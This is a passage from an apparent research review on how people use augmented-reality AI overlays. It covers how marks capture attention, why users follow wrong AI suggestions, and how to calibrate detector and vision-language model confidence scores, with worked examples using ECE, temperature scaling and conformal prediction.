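The marks were also very unreliable. Each civilian in the street had a one-in-three chance of being marked by mistake, so the soldiers typically saw three or four false marks along with the correct one. Only about 20 to 25% of the marks were therefore correct, and the researchers had warned the soldiers about false marks. If a drop in reliability to 75% was enough to reduce attention capture in Yeh and Wickens's experiment, marks this unreliable should cause very little of it. The soldiers did not look at the approaching figure any sooner when he was marked, perhaps because he too could come from only four places. Since the marks did not draw the soldiers' eyes to him, they were unlikely to draw them away from anything else.

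The study is therefore good evidence that boxes don't necessarily stop people from monitoring something they know to watch for. It doesn't show whether reliable marks lead people to miss something they don't expect.

### Boxes, glows and fewer marks

A bounding box has a hard edge that divides the scene into marked and unmarked areas. Soft highlighting uses a blur or glow that blends into the surroundings, which might make people less likely to treat the unmarked areas as ruled out. Gardony and colleagues cite experiments by Kneusel and Mozer, published in 2017, in which people consistently searched better with soft highlights than with hard ones. But researchers have mostly tested such subtle marks on still images, in tasks that don't affect anyone's safety.

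In the Army's moving scene, the glow mainly annoyed people. Frustration scores averaged 45 with the glow, 38.3 with boxes and 36.2 with no marks, and only the difference between the glow and no marks was significant. Several soldiers also complained of eye discomfort. The researchers had given the glow a speckled texture to imitate the low resolution of current headsets, and they suspect that this texture flickered as the figure moved. A smoother glow might therefore do better.

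Marks can also hide the objects they mark. In Yeh and colleagues' experiment, people had to tell friend from foe by which way a tank or soldier was facing. They did this slightly faster when the frame stayed near the bottom of the display than when it lay over the target, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Gardony and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the box and the glow clear of the figure's body.

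Drawing fewer marks reduces clutter, but it leaves more hazards unmarked and may make the remaining marks stand out more. A designer could instead mark every candidate and let the user choose among them. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, a conference abstract, describes experiments in which yellow boxes around all 24 items in a display reduced errors with the faintest targets. When every item has a box, the boxes give no item priority over the others. This approach works only if the software can find all the candidates. On a real road, it would fill the windscreen with boxes and might still leave a hazard such as a deer unmarked.

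Clutter unrelated to the task can also matter. In *On the Go with AR*, Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025) had 24 people in see-through headsets walk through an indoor space looking for 12 glowing "gems", half of them real lamps and half virtual. In the dense trials, virtual coverings hid about two-thirds of the wall surface, while the sparse trials had few virtual additions. Every trial also included a virtual Godzilla, 1.9 metres tall, about halfway along the route.

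Eight of the 24 people did not notice Godzilla in any of their eight trials. The other 16 were more likely to notice it for the first time in a sparse trial than in a dense one, even though people turned their heads more in the dense trials. A virtual ring that guided people's walking had a larger effect. In half of the trials, people had to stay inside the ring as it moved at 0.92 metres a second, and only one person noticed Godzilla for the first time in one of these trials.

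Neither result directly shows that an AI overlay would make people miss hazards. The dense scenes contained decoration rather than the labels and outlines an AI overlay adds. Godzilla was virtual, so people could see it only when it was within the headset's small display area, and the ring made them turn their heads less. The ring result is still a concern for delivery glasses, because following walking directions on a display may leave the wearer with less attention for looking around.

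Another option is a mark that fades once the user has looked at the object, which should free attention for the rest of the scene. Yeh and colleagues' frames and the Army study's boxes did not fade this way, so neither experiment shows whether fading helps. One obvious risk is that a driver may think a pedestrian whose outline has faded has left the road. Keeping a faint outline until the pedestrian is out of danger would make that mistake less likely.

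### What people remember afterwards

Some researchers instead test what people remember of their surroundings. Kumaran, Bullock and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall*, had 24 people search a university concourse for virtual gems. They searched once with each of three aids (virtual arrows above the gems, an on-screen compass and an on-screen radar) and once with no aid. All three aids made the search faster. In a memory test at the end, people were much worse at identifying the real objects on the concourse than the virtual ones.

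Eye tracking offers a partial explanation, since people looked outside the headset's display area less often with the compass or radar than with no aid. But each person took the memory test only once, after searching under all four conditions, so the test cannot show that any particular aid made them forget real objects. People also had good reason to concentrate on virtual objects, because all the gems were virtual.

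That last point may explain much of the result. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where half of the gems were real, people's recall of real and virtual objects did not differ significantly. Their test covered only six objects and the space was smaller and indoors, so the two studies are hard to compare directly. Still, both results fit the idea that people remember the layer of the scene, real or virtual, that their task concerns.

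Kunapuli, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene*, ran a larger test in a more crowded setting. Their 32 participants stood in the doorway of an office with 16 real and 16 virtual objects, and had 45 seconds at a time to find and select objects from a list. After four trials, they took a surprise memory test on objects that had not been on the list, mixed with objects that had never been in the room. The researchers then told participants to remember the room, changed the objects and repeated the procedure.

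People answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They recalled virtual objects slightly better than real ones, but only among medium and large objects and among those that looked out of place in an office. Telling people to remember the room improved their recall only a little. In a combined analysis, the best predictor of recall was the time an object spent in the centre of the view, which accounted for just 3.3% of the variation. Whether the object was real or virtual accounted for about 0.2%, too little to distinguish from zero. These results give little support to the idea that people in headsets generally stop noticing the physical world.

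Kunapuli and colleagues treat recall as a conservative measure of attention. People who remember an object must have attended to it, unless they are guessing. But people also forget things they have seen, so failing to recall an object doesn't show that they missed it. A driver can brake for a cyclist and forget the cyclist by evening. Recall also doesn't show when someone noticed an object. A person who remembers a filing cabinet may have looked at it in the first minute and ignored it from then on. If the object were a car about to pull out, that early look would not help.

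All three studies also lack a condition without augmented reality, so they cannot show how much people would have remembered of the same place without a headset. They mostly tested memory for objects that people had little reason to watch, such as chairs, umbrellas and desk lamps.

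## When users follow a wrong annotation

In the experiments on missed targets, the marks were mostly right, but users missed something else in view. A mark can also be wrong about the object it marks. Suppose a courier's glasses draw an arrow over the door of number 16 when the parcel is for number 18, and both doors have large, legible numbers. A courier who leaves the parcel at number 16 does so despite looking straight at the number that shows the arrow is wrong. Displaced judgement of this kind is puzzling because reading a door number seems so easy. Other checks are much harder, and these differences in difficulty probably explain much of the variation in how often people follow a wrong mark.

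### An experiment with lookalikes

In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 students wearing see-through headsets searched a room for small models made of coloured toy blocks. The room held 48 models, spread across 180 degrees at three heights, and many of them looked alike. Before each search, the student had five seconds to study an image of the target.

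Each student did 12 searches unaided and 12 with each of three aids. One aid was a green arrow that kept pointing at the suggested model as the student's head turned. Another was a minimap that showed the room from above, with a yellow box around the suggested model. The third was a picture of the target, which stayed on the display throughout the search but didn't show where the target was.

The aids were always right for half of the students and wrong in two of every 12 searches (17%) for the other 28. In those searches the target was not in the room, and the arrow and minimap indicated a lookalike that differed from it in two respects, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select an all-blue model that stood for "not present". The researchers had warned this group in capital letters that the aids might not be perfectly reliable.

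Without any aid, students were correct in about 65% of searches. With the arrow, they were correct in 89% of searches when it was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, they were correct in 80% when it was right and 43% when it was wrong. Results with a wrong minimap were almost the same as with a wrong arrow.

The picture had an advantage in this comparison. A wrong arrow pointed at the wrong object, but in the corresponding picture trials the picture still showed the true target, which was absent from the scene. Students with the picture therefore never received false information, but they still got most of these searches wrong. The estimates are also rough, because each of the 28 students did only two such searches with each aid, for a total of 56 per aid.

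Searches also took about 15 seconds longer with the picture than with the arrow, and longer than with no aid at all. A designer who wants fewer people to follow wrong marks may have to give up most of the marks' time savings.

### Why a wrong mark is convincing

Warden and colleagues attribute the difference between the aids mainly to memory. A student who follows an arrow to a model has to compare it with an image seen several seconds earlier, and memory of the details fades quickly. A student with the picture can look back and forth between it and the model. This probably explains why the lookalikes were so effective, because a student with a hazy memory of the right model can easily miss one block of the wrong colour.

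Checking also takes time. The arrow marked one candidate, which students could accept with a single button press. Students who doubted it had to search the rest of the room for a better one, and because the target was absent, they could end that search only by giving up. Students who correctly rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who did not took 11. The courier can check much faster, because the right door is next to the wrong one and a glance at either number is enough to tell which is which.

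Time pressure should make people less willing to slow down. The instructions asked for both speed and accuracy, so each person had to decide how much speed to give up. But the experiment did not compare hurried with unhurried searches, so it cannot show how much of the problem would disappear if people had more time.

Users may also follow a wrong mark because of how it looks. An outline that stays on a postbox as the car moves can seem like part of the postbox, while a line of text reading "possible pedestrian, 60%" is clearly an estimate. Warden and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, arguing that students followed the arrow because it was the most realistic and compelling cue. Their minimap results are evidence against it. The minimap was fixed to the display rather than to anything in the room, yet students did just as badly when it was wrong. The arrow and the minimap both give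 a location and leave the user to check it from memory.

Warden and colleagues also cite *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) as evidence that people follow wrong cues more readily on a helmet display than on other displays. Its main results concern the trade-off between cluttering the view and making people look down. When the display showed little, people found cued targets better with a helmet display than with a handheld one, however precise the cue was. They did worse when it also showed irrelevant data, and their performance fell further as the amount of data they had to inspect grew. Clutter also affects checking, because people can verify a mark only if the graphics leave the object visible.

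### When following the mark is the better bet

If marks are usually right, following them can be the best policy even though it sometimes fails. A user who accepts a wrong mark has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

The 2023 results allow a rough calculation of when each aid is worth having. Let *r* be the share of searches in which the aid is right. If the accuracy rates stay fixed, expected accuracy is 0.89*r* + 0.13(1 − *r*) = 0.13 + 0.76*r* with the arrow and 0.80*r* + 0.43(1 − *r*) = 0.43 + 0.37*r* with the picture.

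| Reliability of the aid | Accuracy with arrow | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 65% | 65% |
| 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% | 65% |
| 90% | 81% | 76% | 65% |

The picture beats no aid when its reliability is above about 59%. The arrow beats no aid above about 68%, and beats the picture above about 77%. At the experiment's reliability of 83%, the arrow beats the picture by only two or three percentage points, though it is also much faster.

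The rates would probably not stay fixed, however. People who often see an arrow fail tend to trust it less, so they would catch more wrong arrows but also reject more correct ones. If the arrow almost never failed, they might catch even fewer than 13% of its errors. The rates also depend on the kind of error. It is easier to notice that a detector has mistaken a litter bin for a pedestrian than that it has confused two nearly identical models. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which matters when deciding how reliable a mark has to be before a device should show it.

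The same figures show that students would have been more accurate if they had always followed the arrow. They would have been correct in 83% of searches, rather than about 76%. They failed to select the indicated model in 11% of the searches in which the arrow was right, and correctly rejected it in only 13% of those in which it was wrong. A student's disagreement with the arrow was therefore a very weak sign that it was wrong. Because right arrows were five times as common as wrong ones, roughly four out of five of the arrows that students overruled were right.

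Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, generalises this point. If a mark is right five times out of six, the initial odds that it is right are 5 to 1. A user who thinks "this looks wrong" should override the mark only if that impression is more than five times as likely when the mark is wrong as when it is right. For the students with the arrow, that ratio was about 13 to 11.

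The courier has much better evidence. Suppose a courier who reads the door number notices 95% of wrong doors and misreads only 1% of right ones. The ratio is 95 to 1, and after a mismatch the odds that the arrow is right are 5 to 95, a 5% chance. Following the arrow would then be a clear mistake, even though it is as reliable as the one in the experiment.

A high rate of following wrong marks does not by itself show that people are gullible, because they may have had no better information. The stronger criticism is that users seldom know how reliable a mark is, so they can't work out whether to defer to it. Deference also defeats the purpose of having a person check. If an employer relies on couriers to catch wrong arrows and the couriers follow every arrow, nobody catches the wrong ones. People who stop judging for themselves may also become worse at it.

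### Advice built into the building

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, expected that attaching information to the surroundings would help people judge an AI's advice. Someone reading a map has to match it to the building. A display that puts the information in the right place saves that effort, which the user can, in theory, spend on checking the advice.

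The 32 participants stood in a real two-floor building, wore an Apple Vision Pro headset and had 20 seconds to choose one of four virtual coffee machines. The best machine was the one that would provide coffee soonest, counting one second for every metre of walking and 15 seconds for every person in the queue. In one version, an "X-ray" view showed the machines and the queuing figures at full size through the walls. In the other, a flat minimap showed the same information. With each view, participants did eight trials with AI suggestions and eight without.

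The simulated AI's nominal accuracy of 75% was an average score. Choosing the best machine earned 1 point, either of two middling machines earned half a point, and the worst earned nothing. In each set of eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was or whether their choices were right.

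People accepted a suggestion that was not the best in 1.41 of the eight trials on average with the X-ray view, compared with 0.72 with the minimap. Only three suggestions in each set were wrong, so people followed about half of the wrong suggestions with the X-ray view and a quarter with the minimap. They chose worse machines with the X-ray view but were no less confident in their choices.

Liu and colleagues propose several causes, based largely on interviews. The figures in a queue overlapped, which made them hard to count. A machine behind a wall looked close even when the walking route to it was long. Some participants were unfamiliar with the view, and some said they trusted the AI's suggestion more because it looked realistic and solid. That last comment supports the idea that an attached mark can seem like part of the world, but the evidence is only a few people's accounts of their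 own reasons.

The numbers fit the perceptual causes better. With the X-ray view, people rejected a suggestion in favour of something worse in 1.63 trials out of eight, compared with 0.84 with the minimap. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as mainly over-reliance because people accepted wrong suggestions more often than random choices would have, and rejected good ones much less often. But both kinds of error roughly doubled between the minimap and the X-ray view. If people had simply become more trusting, they should have rejected fewer good suggestions. It seems more likely that they could not read the evidence well, so they relied on the AI more and also chose badly when they rejected its suggestions.

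Without the AI, participants' median score was 0.66 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the minimap. The AI alone scored 0.75, so deferring to it made sense with the X-ray view but not with the minimap. With the AI's help, participants scored 0.70 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the minimap. Those using the X-ray view would have done better on average by following every suggestion, including the wrong ones. Discouraging them from deferring, without making the queues and routes easier to see, might have lowered their scores.

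There is weaker evidence that people using the X-ray view also thought less carefully. With AI suggestions, people decided in 11.2 seconds using the X-ray view and 12.1 using the minimap, after the researchers subtracted the time spent finding the first two machines. But people may have spent some of that time assessing the first machine, and without the subtraction they were slower with the X-ray view.

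The X-ray view had one clear benefit. Afterwards, people were better at pointing to the machine they had chosen, with a median error rate of zero compared with 8% for the minimap. It might therefore suit someone who already knows where to go and needs to get there. The study also differs from the courier's problem because the machines and queues were virtual, so people were checking one set of graphics against another, with no real object in view that could have settled the question.

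### More than one cue, and a real detector

A second mark may reassure a user who doubts the first. In some experiments, Warden paired a cue for general direction with one for exact location. In one condition, the cues were wrong in 17% of trials. Both cues in a pair then indicated the same wrong object, so the second added no independent evidence. The same is true of any overlay that draws an outline and a caption from a single detection.

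On the desktop screen and in the augmented-reality headset, people made about as many errors with two wrong cues as with one. When Warden pooled these results with those from virtual reality, two wrong cues led to slightly more errors than one, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The headset results did not repeat the 2023 pattern in which the aid that helped most when right did the most harm when wrong. A line leading to the target was the fastest single cue, but when the cues were wrong, people did not make reliably more errors with the line than with a minimap. Each person saw few wrong cues, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

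Wrong cues led to errors much less often overall than in the 2023 experiment, where the wrong arrow produced errors in 87% of searches. On the desktop screen, people made errors in 25% of trials with a wrong cue, 3% with a correct cue and 13% with none. In the headset, the figures were 51%, 3% and 25%. One likely reason is that these scenes contained rocks, logs and pieces of metal and plastic, which are easier to tell apart than block models. The true target was also always present, so people who rejected the cue could still find it.

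Warden suggests that people deferred more in the headset because its narrow field of view made it harder to check the rest of the scene. On the desktop screen, they could see the true target in their peripheral vision. Searching without a cue was also harder in the headset, which gave people another reason to rely on cues. Warden also reports that in Yeh and Wickens's 2001 experiment, people accepted wrongly cued targets 40% of the time.

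All of these experiments used errors that the researchers had planned. Raikwar (2024), in *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience*, tested a real object detector because its errors might affect people differently from planned ones. A camera on the front of a video headset sent images to a small neural network, which had been trained on computer-generated images to recognize 40 block models. An arrow pointed to the block model that the network identified as the target, and was right 88.9% of the time on average. Twenty-five people used this arrow, and another 28 used one that was always right.

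The perfect arrow raised accuracy from 88.5% to 98.8% and cut the average search from 9.2 seconds to 3.7. The detector's arrow left accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.7% versus 89.6% unaided, and saved only about 1.4 seconds. An error rate of 11% was therefore enough to remove most of the benefit. These participants were already about as accurate as the detector, so it could do little more than speed up their searches.

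When the detector was wrong, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 33.1%, and people followed 88 of its 112 wrong suggestions. These figures are not fully consistent, since following 88 of 112 would leave accuracy at most 21%, but they still show that people usually followed a real detector's errors too. Raikwar concludes that the bias was worse than with planned errors, but the reported accuracy of 33% is well above the 13% for the wrong arrow in 2023.

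Many people seem to have noticed a problem, since searches took 16.3 seconds on average when the arrow was wrong and 7.3 when it was right. Raikwar infers that they saw that the suggestion looked wrong, searched for a better match, failed to find one and went back to the arrow. A warning to be more careful would not help such people much, because they had already tried to judge the suggestion. The arrow could also correct itself once the camera had a view of the true target, so some users may have taken a jump as a sign that it was unreliable.

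Limited early evidence suggests the same is true of language models. For a master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) had 18 people do tasks in augmented reality with guidance from a language model that made mistakes. Those who trusted the model more followed more of its wrong guidance, performed worse and, according to eye tracking, checked less. Trust fell after early errors and then levelled off. The study was small and did not control who trusted the model, so it cannot show that trust caused the poor performance. People who found the tasks difficult might have both trusted the model more and done worse.

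### Making a mark easier to check

A check is worth making when (1 − *r*)*dL* > *C*, where *r* is the mark's reliability, *d* is the chance that the check exposes a wrong mark, *L* is the loss this prevents and *C* is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose one arrow in 20 is wrong, reading the door number exposes 95% of the errors, and a misdelivered parcel means a ten-minute return trip for the courier. Checking then saves an average of 28.5 seconds per parcel, which easily justifies a one-second look. If only one arrow in 1,000 is wrong, the look saves just 0.57 seconds on average, so a courier who cares only about time has reason to stop looking, even though a customer may lose a parcel as a result.

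Designers can therefore make a check more likely to expose an error or reduce the effort it takes. Telling people to be careful does neither, which may be why it achieved so little in these experiments. Warden and colleagues and Raikwar both told participants that the system could be wrong, and most still followed it when it was. Showing the system's confidence beside each mark could at least help people see which marks deserve a closer look.

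A reference picture makes a check more informative because users don't have to rely on memory. In the 2023 experiment, searches with a picture were slow mainly because it didn't show where the target was. The obvious remedy is to show an arrow as well, and Warden included pairs of this kind. In the headset, when cues were always right, searches took 3.1 seconds with a picture and a line to the target and 2.9 seconds with the line alone, so the picture added almost no time. People may have compared the picture with the target very quickly, or they may have ignored the picture and followed the line. Searches with wrong cues would help show which, but Warden's analysis of those searches left out the pairs that contained a picture.

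Another approach is to have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's suggestion. They then have to look at the evidence, and any disagreement becomes obvious. In the coffee-machine study, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the minimap they usually made their own choice and then compared it with the AI's. With the X-ray view, people more often started from the suggestion. Liu and colleagues recommend trying prompts that make people think before accepting advice, but their study did not test any. The interviews also don't show that judging first prevented errors. The minimap made the evidence easy to read, which could explain both why people judged for themselves and why they judged well.

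This approach also defeats much of the purpose of an overlay. It may suit radiologists, who have time to search a scan before switching on the marks, but couriers would have to find every door themselves before seeing the arrow.

For most uses, the glasses should probably show the one detail that separates a right mark from a wrong one, so that users can check it quickly. They could display a large "18" beside the arrow, and the courier would only have to match it to the number on the door. A photograph of the house would be less useful on a street where all the houses look alike. In the coffee-machine study, a plain number above each queue would have saved people from counting overlapping figures, and a label with the walking distance would have corrected the impression that a machine behind the wall was close. Liu and colleagues suggest testing numerical labels and warning people when a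 route is much longer than it looks.

The night driver has no reference picture to consult and perhaps a second to decide. The outline should at least leave the figure inside it uncovered, so that the driver can see whether it has legs. Aiming a headlamp beam at the suspected pedestrian might help further, because it would mark the spot and let the driver see whether a person or a postbox is there. The beam would have to avoid dazzling the person.

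## Matching the system's stated confidence to its accuracy

Showing a confidence figure beside each mark can help users decide which marks to check, but only if the figures match how often the marks are correct. Suppose the night display labels 500 outlines "95%" and only 430 of them surround a pedestrian. A driver who trusts the labels would expect 25 wrong outlines, but there are 70.

### Calibration, accuracy and trust

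A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence score *p* it gives, a fraction *p* of the labels with that score are correct: P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A detector that is right only 55% of the time is calibrated if it scores every label 0.55, while one that is right 95% of the time is miscalibrated if it scores every label 0.99. Calibrated scores can also be useless. In the toy-block experiment, the imperfect arrow was right in 83% of searches. An "83%" beside every arrow would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped students decide which arrows to doubt. To do that, the scores must be higher for right labels than for wrong ones, a property statisticians call discrimination.

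Measuring how well a system's confidence scores are calibrated does not show how much users will trust them. People can ignore a well-calibrated score or believe a badly calibrated one.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort labels into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

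ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *N* is the total number of labels. Bin *k* contains *n*ₖ labels, their average confidence is *c*ₖ, and *a*ₖ is the share of them that are correct. The table gives a worked example with 1,000 labels from a hypothetical detector.

| Confidence | Labels | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.045 |
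| 80% | 300 | 198 | 66% | 0.14 | 0.042 |
| 60% | 200 | 114 | 57% | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| All | 1,000 | 742 | 74.2% | | **0.093** |

The scores are therefore off by 9.3 percentage points on average, always in the direction of overconfidence.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between each label's confidence *p*ᵢ and its outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong:

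Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A label with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The 1,000 labels have a Brier score of 0.187, where 0 would be perfect. Changing the three confidence levels to 86%, 66% and 57% would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.177. Giving every label a confidence of 74.2% would also reduce the ECE to zero, but the Brier score would rise from 0.187 to 0.191 because the confidence levels would no longer separate the more reliable labels from the less reliable ones.

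A detector can also be well calibrated on average but dangerously overconfident in some cases. Suppose it gives 1,000 labels a confidence of 95%, 950 in daylight and 50 at night. If 912 of the daylight labels (96%) and 38 of the night labels (76%) are correct, then 95% are correct overall and the ECE is zero, even though nearly a quarter of the night labels are wrong. The same could happen if the 50 labels were for cyclists and the rest for pedestrians.

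Some researchers object that ECE depends too much on the fullest bins. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes an alternative that counts every bin equally. This alternative would not expose the night problem, though, because the day and night labels are in the same bin. To expose it, engineers have to calculate the error separately for each condition and each class of object.

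### What is different about a live view

Engineers usually count a detector's box as correct only if it has the right class and overlaps the object's true box enough. They measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) explains that calibration compares confidence with precision, the share of detected boxes that are correct. A stricter overlap rule makes fewer boxes correct, so a confidence score can match how often a pedestrian is present but be higher than how often the box fits closely enough.

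Precision can also vary across the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore proposes a version of ECE that groups boxes by position and size as well as confidence. In one comparison, a correction that ignored position and size had an ordinary ECE of 1.1%, compared with 2.2% for one that used them. But maps of the error across the image showed that using them improved calibration significantly.

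*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) argues that calibrating precise location can be unreasonable in practice, because most detectors discard overlapping boxes before giving their output. In an overlay, delay or parallax can also put the outline beside the pedestrian on the windscreen, even when the box fits them in the camera image. If the stated confidence is meant to cover location, the developer should therefore check where the outline appears to the driver.

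Errors also tend to last from one frame to the next. If a detector mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian, it will probably make the same mistake a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose the chance of a false outline in any frame is 10%. If errors were independent between frames, a false outline would appear in three successive frames only 0.1% of the time. If errors persist, the chance is close to 10%, and waiting for three frames before drawing an outline removes very few mistakes. Persistence also makes a test look larger than it is, since 1,000 frames may be 33 seconds of video of the same few pedestrians.

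A detector gives no confidence score to an object it misses, so it could be perfectly calibrated on the boxes it draws and still miss many objects. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the exclusion of missed objects as a drawback of several measures designed for detectors. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) kept every box that a widely used detector scored above 0.001, and 11 to 18% of objects still had no matching box.

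### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. A detector computes a raw number *z* for each box and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Temperature scaling divides every *z* by a single number *T*, the temperature, before this conversion. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the scores best fit the outcomes on labelled images they did not use for training. A *T* above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

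For the 1,000 labels in the table, the best *T* is about 1.7. It lowers confidence scores of 95%, 80% and 60% to 85%, 69% and 56%, and reduces the ECE from 0.093 to 0.017. The order of the scores stays the same, so a wrong label that scored higher than a right one still does.

Temperature scaling is not guaranteed to improve calibration on new images, and it can worsen it. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested a model whose stated confidence was slightly too low on clean photographs. A temperature of 0.5 reduced the ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In simulated severe darkness, the model was right 22% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 87%. The same temperature turns a stated confidence of 87% into about 98%, and it raised the ECE in severe darkness from 0.650 to 0.756.

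Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed for similar scores, and its only constraint is that it cannot reverse the order of two scores. With enough data, it can correct gaps of different sizes, like those in the table. Taylor and colleagues describe a test by Kuzucu and colleagues on street images with artificial fog, in which isotonic regression reduced a location-aware calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0. Recalibration did not correct the less accurate box placement caused by the fog, because it changes only the confidence scores.

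Other methods use more information about each box. Taylor and colleagues trained a model on 21,831 frames of driving footage to estimate the probability that a box is real from its score, size, position, overlap with stronger boxes and some of the detector's internal outputs. On new frames from the same collection, the model's ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. But on foggy images from another collection, boxes it rated about 9% likely to be real were real 17% of the time.

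The very low error is also less impressive than it looks. The detector produced about 150 candidate boxes per frame in the training footage, and most of them presumably contained nothing. A model can have a low ECE largely by scoring empty boxes near zero, while the boxes a driver might see have little effect on the average.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. In the simplest version, engineers choose an acceptable error rate *α*, such as 10%, and run the detector on *n* labelled objects that they did not use for training. For each object, they subtract from 1 the probability that the detector gave to the true class, so a large result means a bad prediction. They sort the results from smallest to largest and call the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, *q*. For each new object, the system then lists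 every class with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 999 labelled objects and an error rate of 10%, the position is 900. If the 900th result is 0.7, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. A dim shape that scores 50% for pedestrian, 35% for cyclist and 15% for postbox is therefore labelled "pedestrian or cyclist".

This works because a new object is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions among the sorted results, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 900. The true class is therefore on the list at least 90% of the time, however bad the detector's scores are, though a worse detector produces longer lists. AR-CP, a method Taylor and colleagues describe for augmented-reality displays, replaces a long list with a broader class, so "car, bus or van" might become "vehicle".

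*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure to put a margin around a box, applying it to each of the four edges. If each edge can be wrong 10% of the time, the whole box can be wrong up to 40% of the time, so the guarantee for the box is only 60%. In practice, the enlarged boxes contained the whole object in 69 to 75% of cases across three driving datasets. Widening the margins only where the detector was less certain made the boxes fit better, raising their average overlap with the true boxes from 75.0% to 80.4% on one dataset.

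The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new cases together with the calibration cases would make no statistical difference. Using a daytime calibration for night driving breaks this condition, as does a change in how common each class is. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates the second problem by changing the mix of classes in a test set.

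Ries and colleagues found that the guarantee still held on a dataset that was new to the detector, but they took the calibration and test images from the same dataset each time. Their result is good evidence for recalibrating a detector when it moves to a new setting. It does not show that an old calibration would have carried over.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases and may not hold for each subgroup, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns. If 5% of objects appear at night, the lists could include the true class 92% of the time by day and 52% at night and still meet a 90% target. Calibrating separately for each class or type of weather solves this only for groups that the engineers thought of and have enough examples of. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to a range of changed conditions that engineers must specify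 in advance.

Most conformal methods for detectors also cover only the objects that the detector found. A related method, conformal risk control, can include missed objects. For each weather condition, Taylor and colleagues measured the average share of objects missed, *R*, at each possible score threshold on *n* labelled images. They then chose the highest threshold that satisfied

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

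The extra 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With *α* set at 20%, the detector missed about 19% of objects in new images of fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, it missed 25% of objects in fog.

With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for night conditions brought misses back within the 20% limit, but the detector then drew between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. No driver could use such a display, so even with a guarantee about misses, the designer still has to decide how many false marks are acceptable.

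### Confidence from vision-language assistants

Developers have three main ways to get a confidence score from an assistant that answers in words. They can prompt it to state one, read the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

Ferdous compared stated confidence with word probabilities in two small models that can run on consumer hardware. The models identified dishes in 100 photographs, choosing from four options, and Ferdous degraded the photographs with blur, glare, darkness and other faults. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% under every condition, even in severe darkness, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. The other model rarely gave a usable confidence figure.

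Ferdous measured discrimination as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's word probabilities scored 0.92 and its stated confidence 0.49. But the model got 99 of the 100 clean photographs right, so both figures depend on a single mistake. Four harder conditions provide better evidence, with 7 to 13 mistakes each. In those, word probabilities scored between 0.91 and 0.96 and stated confidence between 0.50 and 0.69. In severe darkness, with 78 mistakes, the scores were 0.62 and 0.68 respectively, so neither measure separated right answers from wrong ones well. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, since the confidence score may not reveal a problem afterwards.

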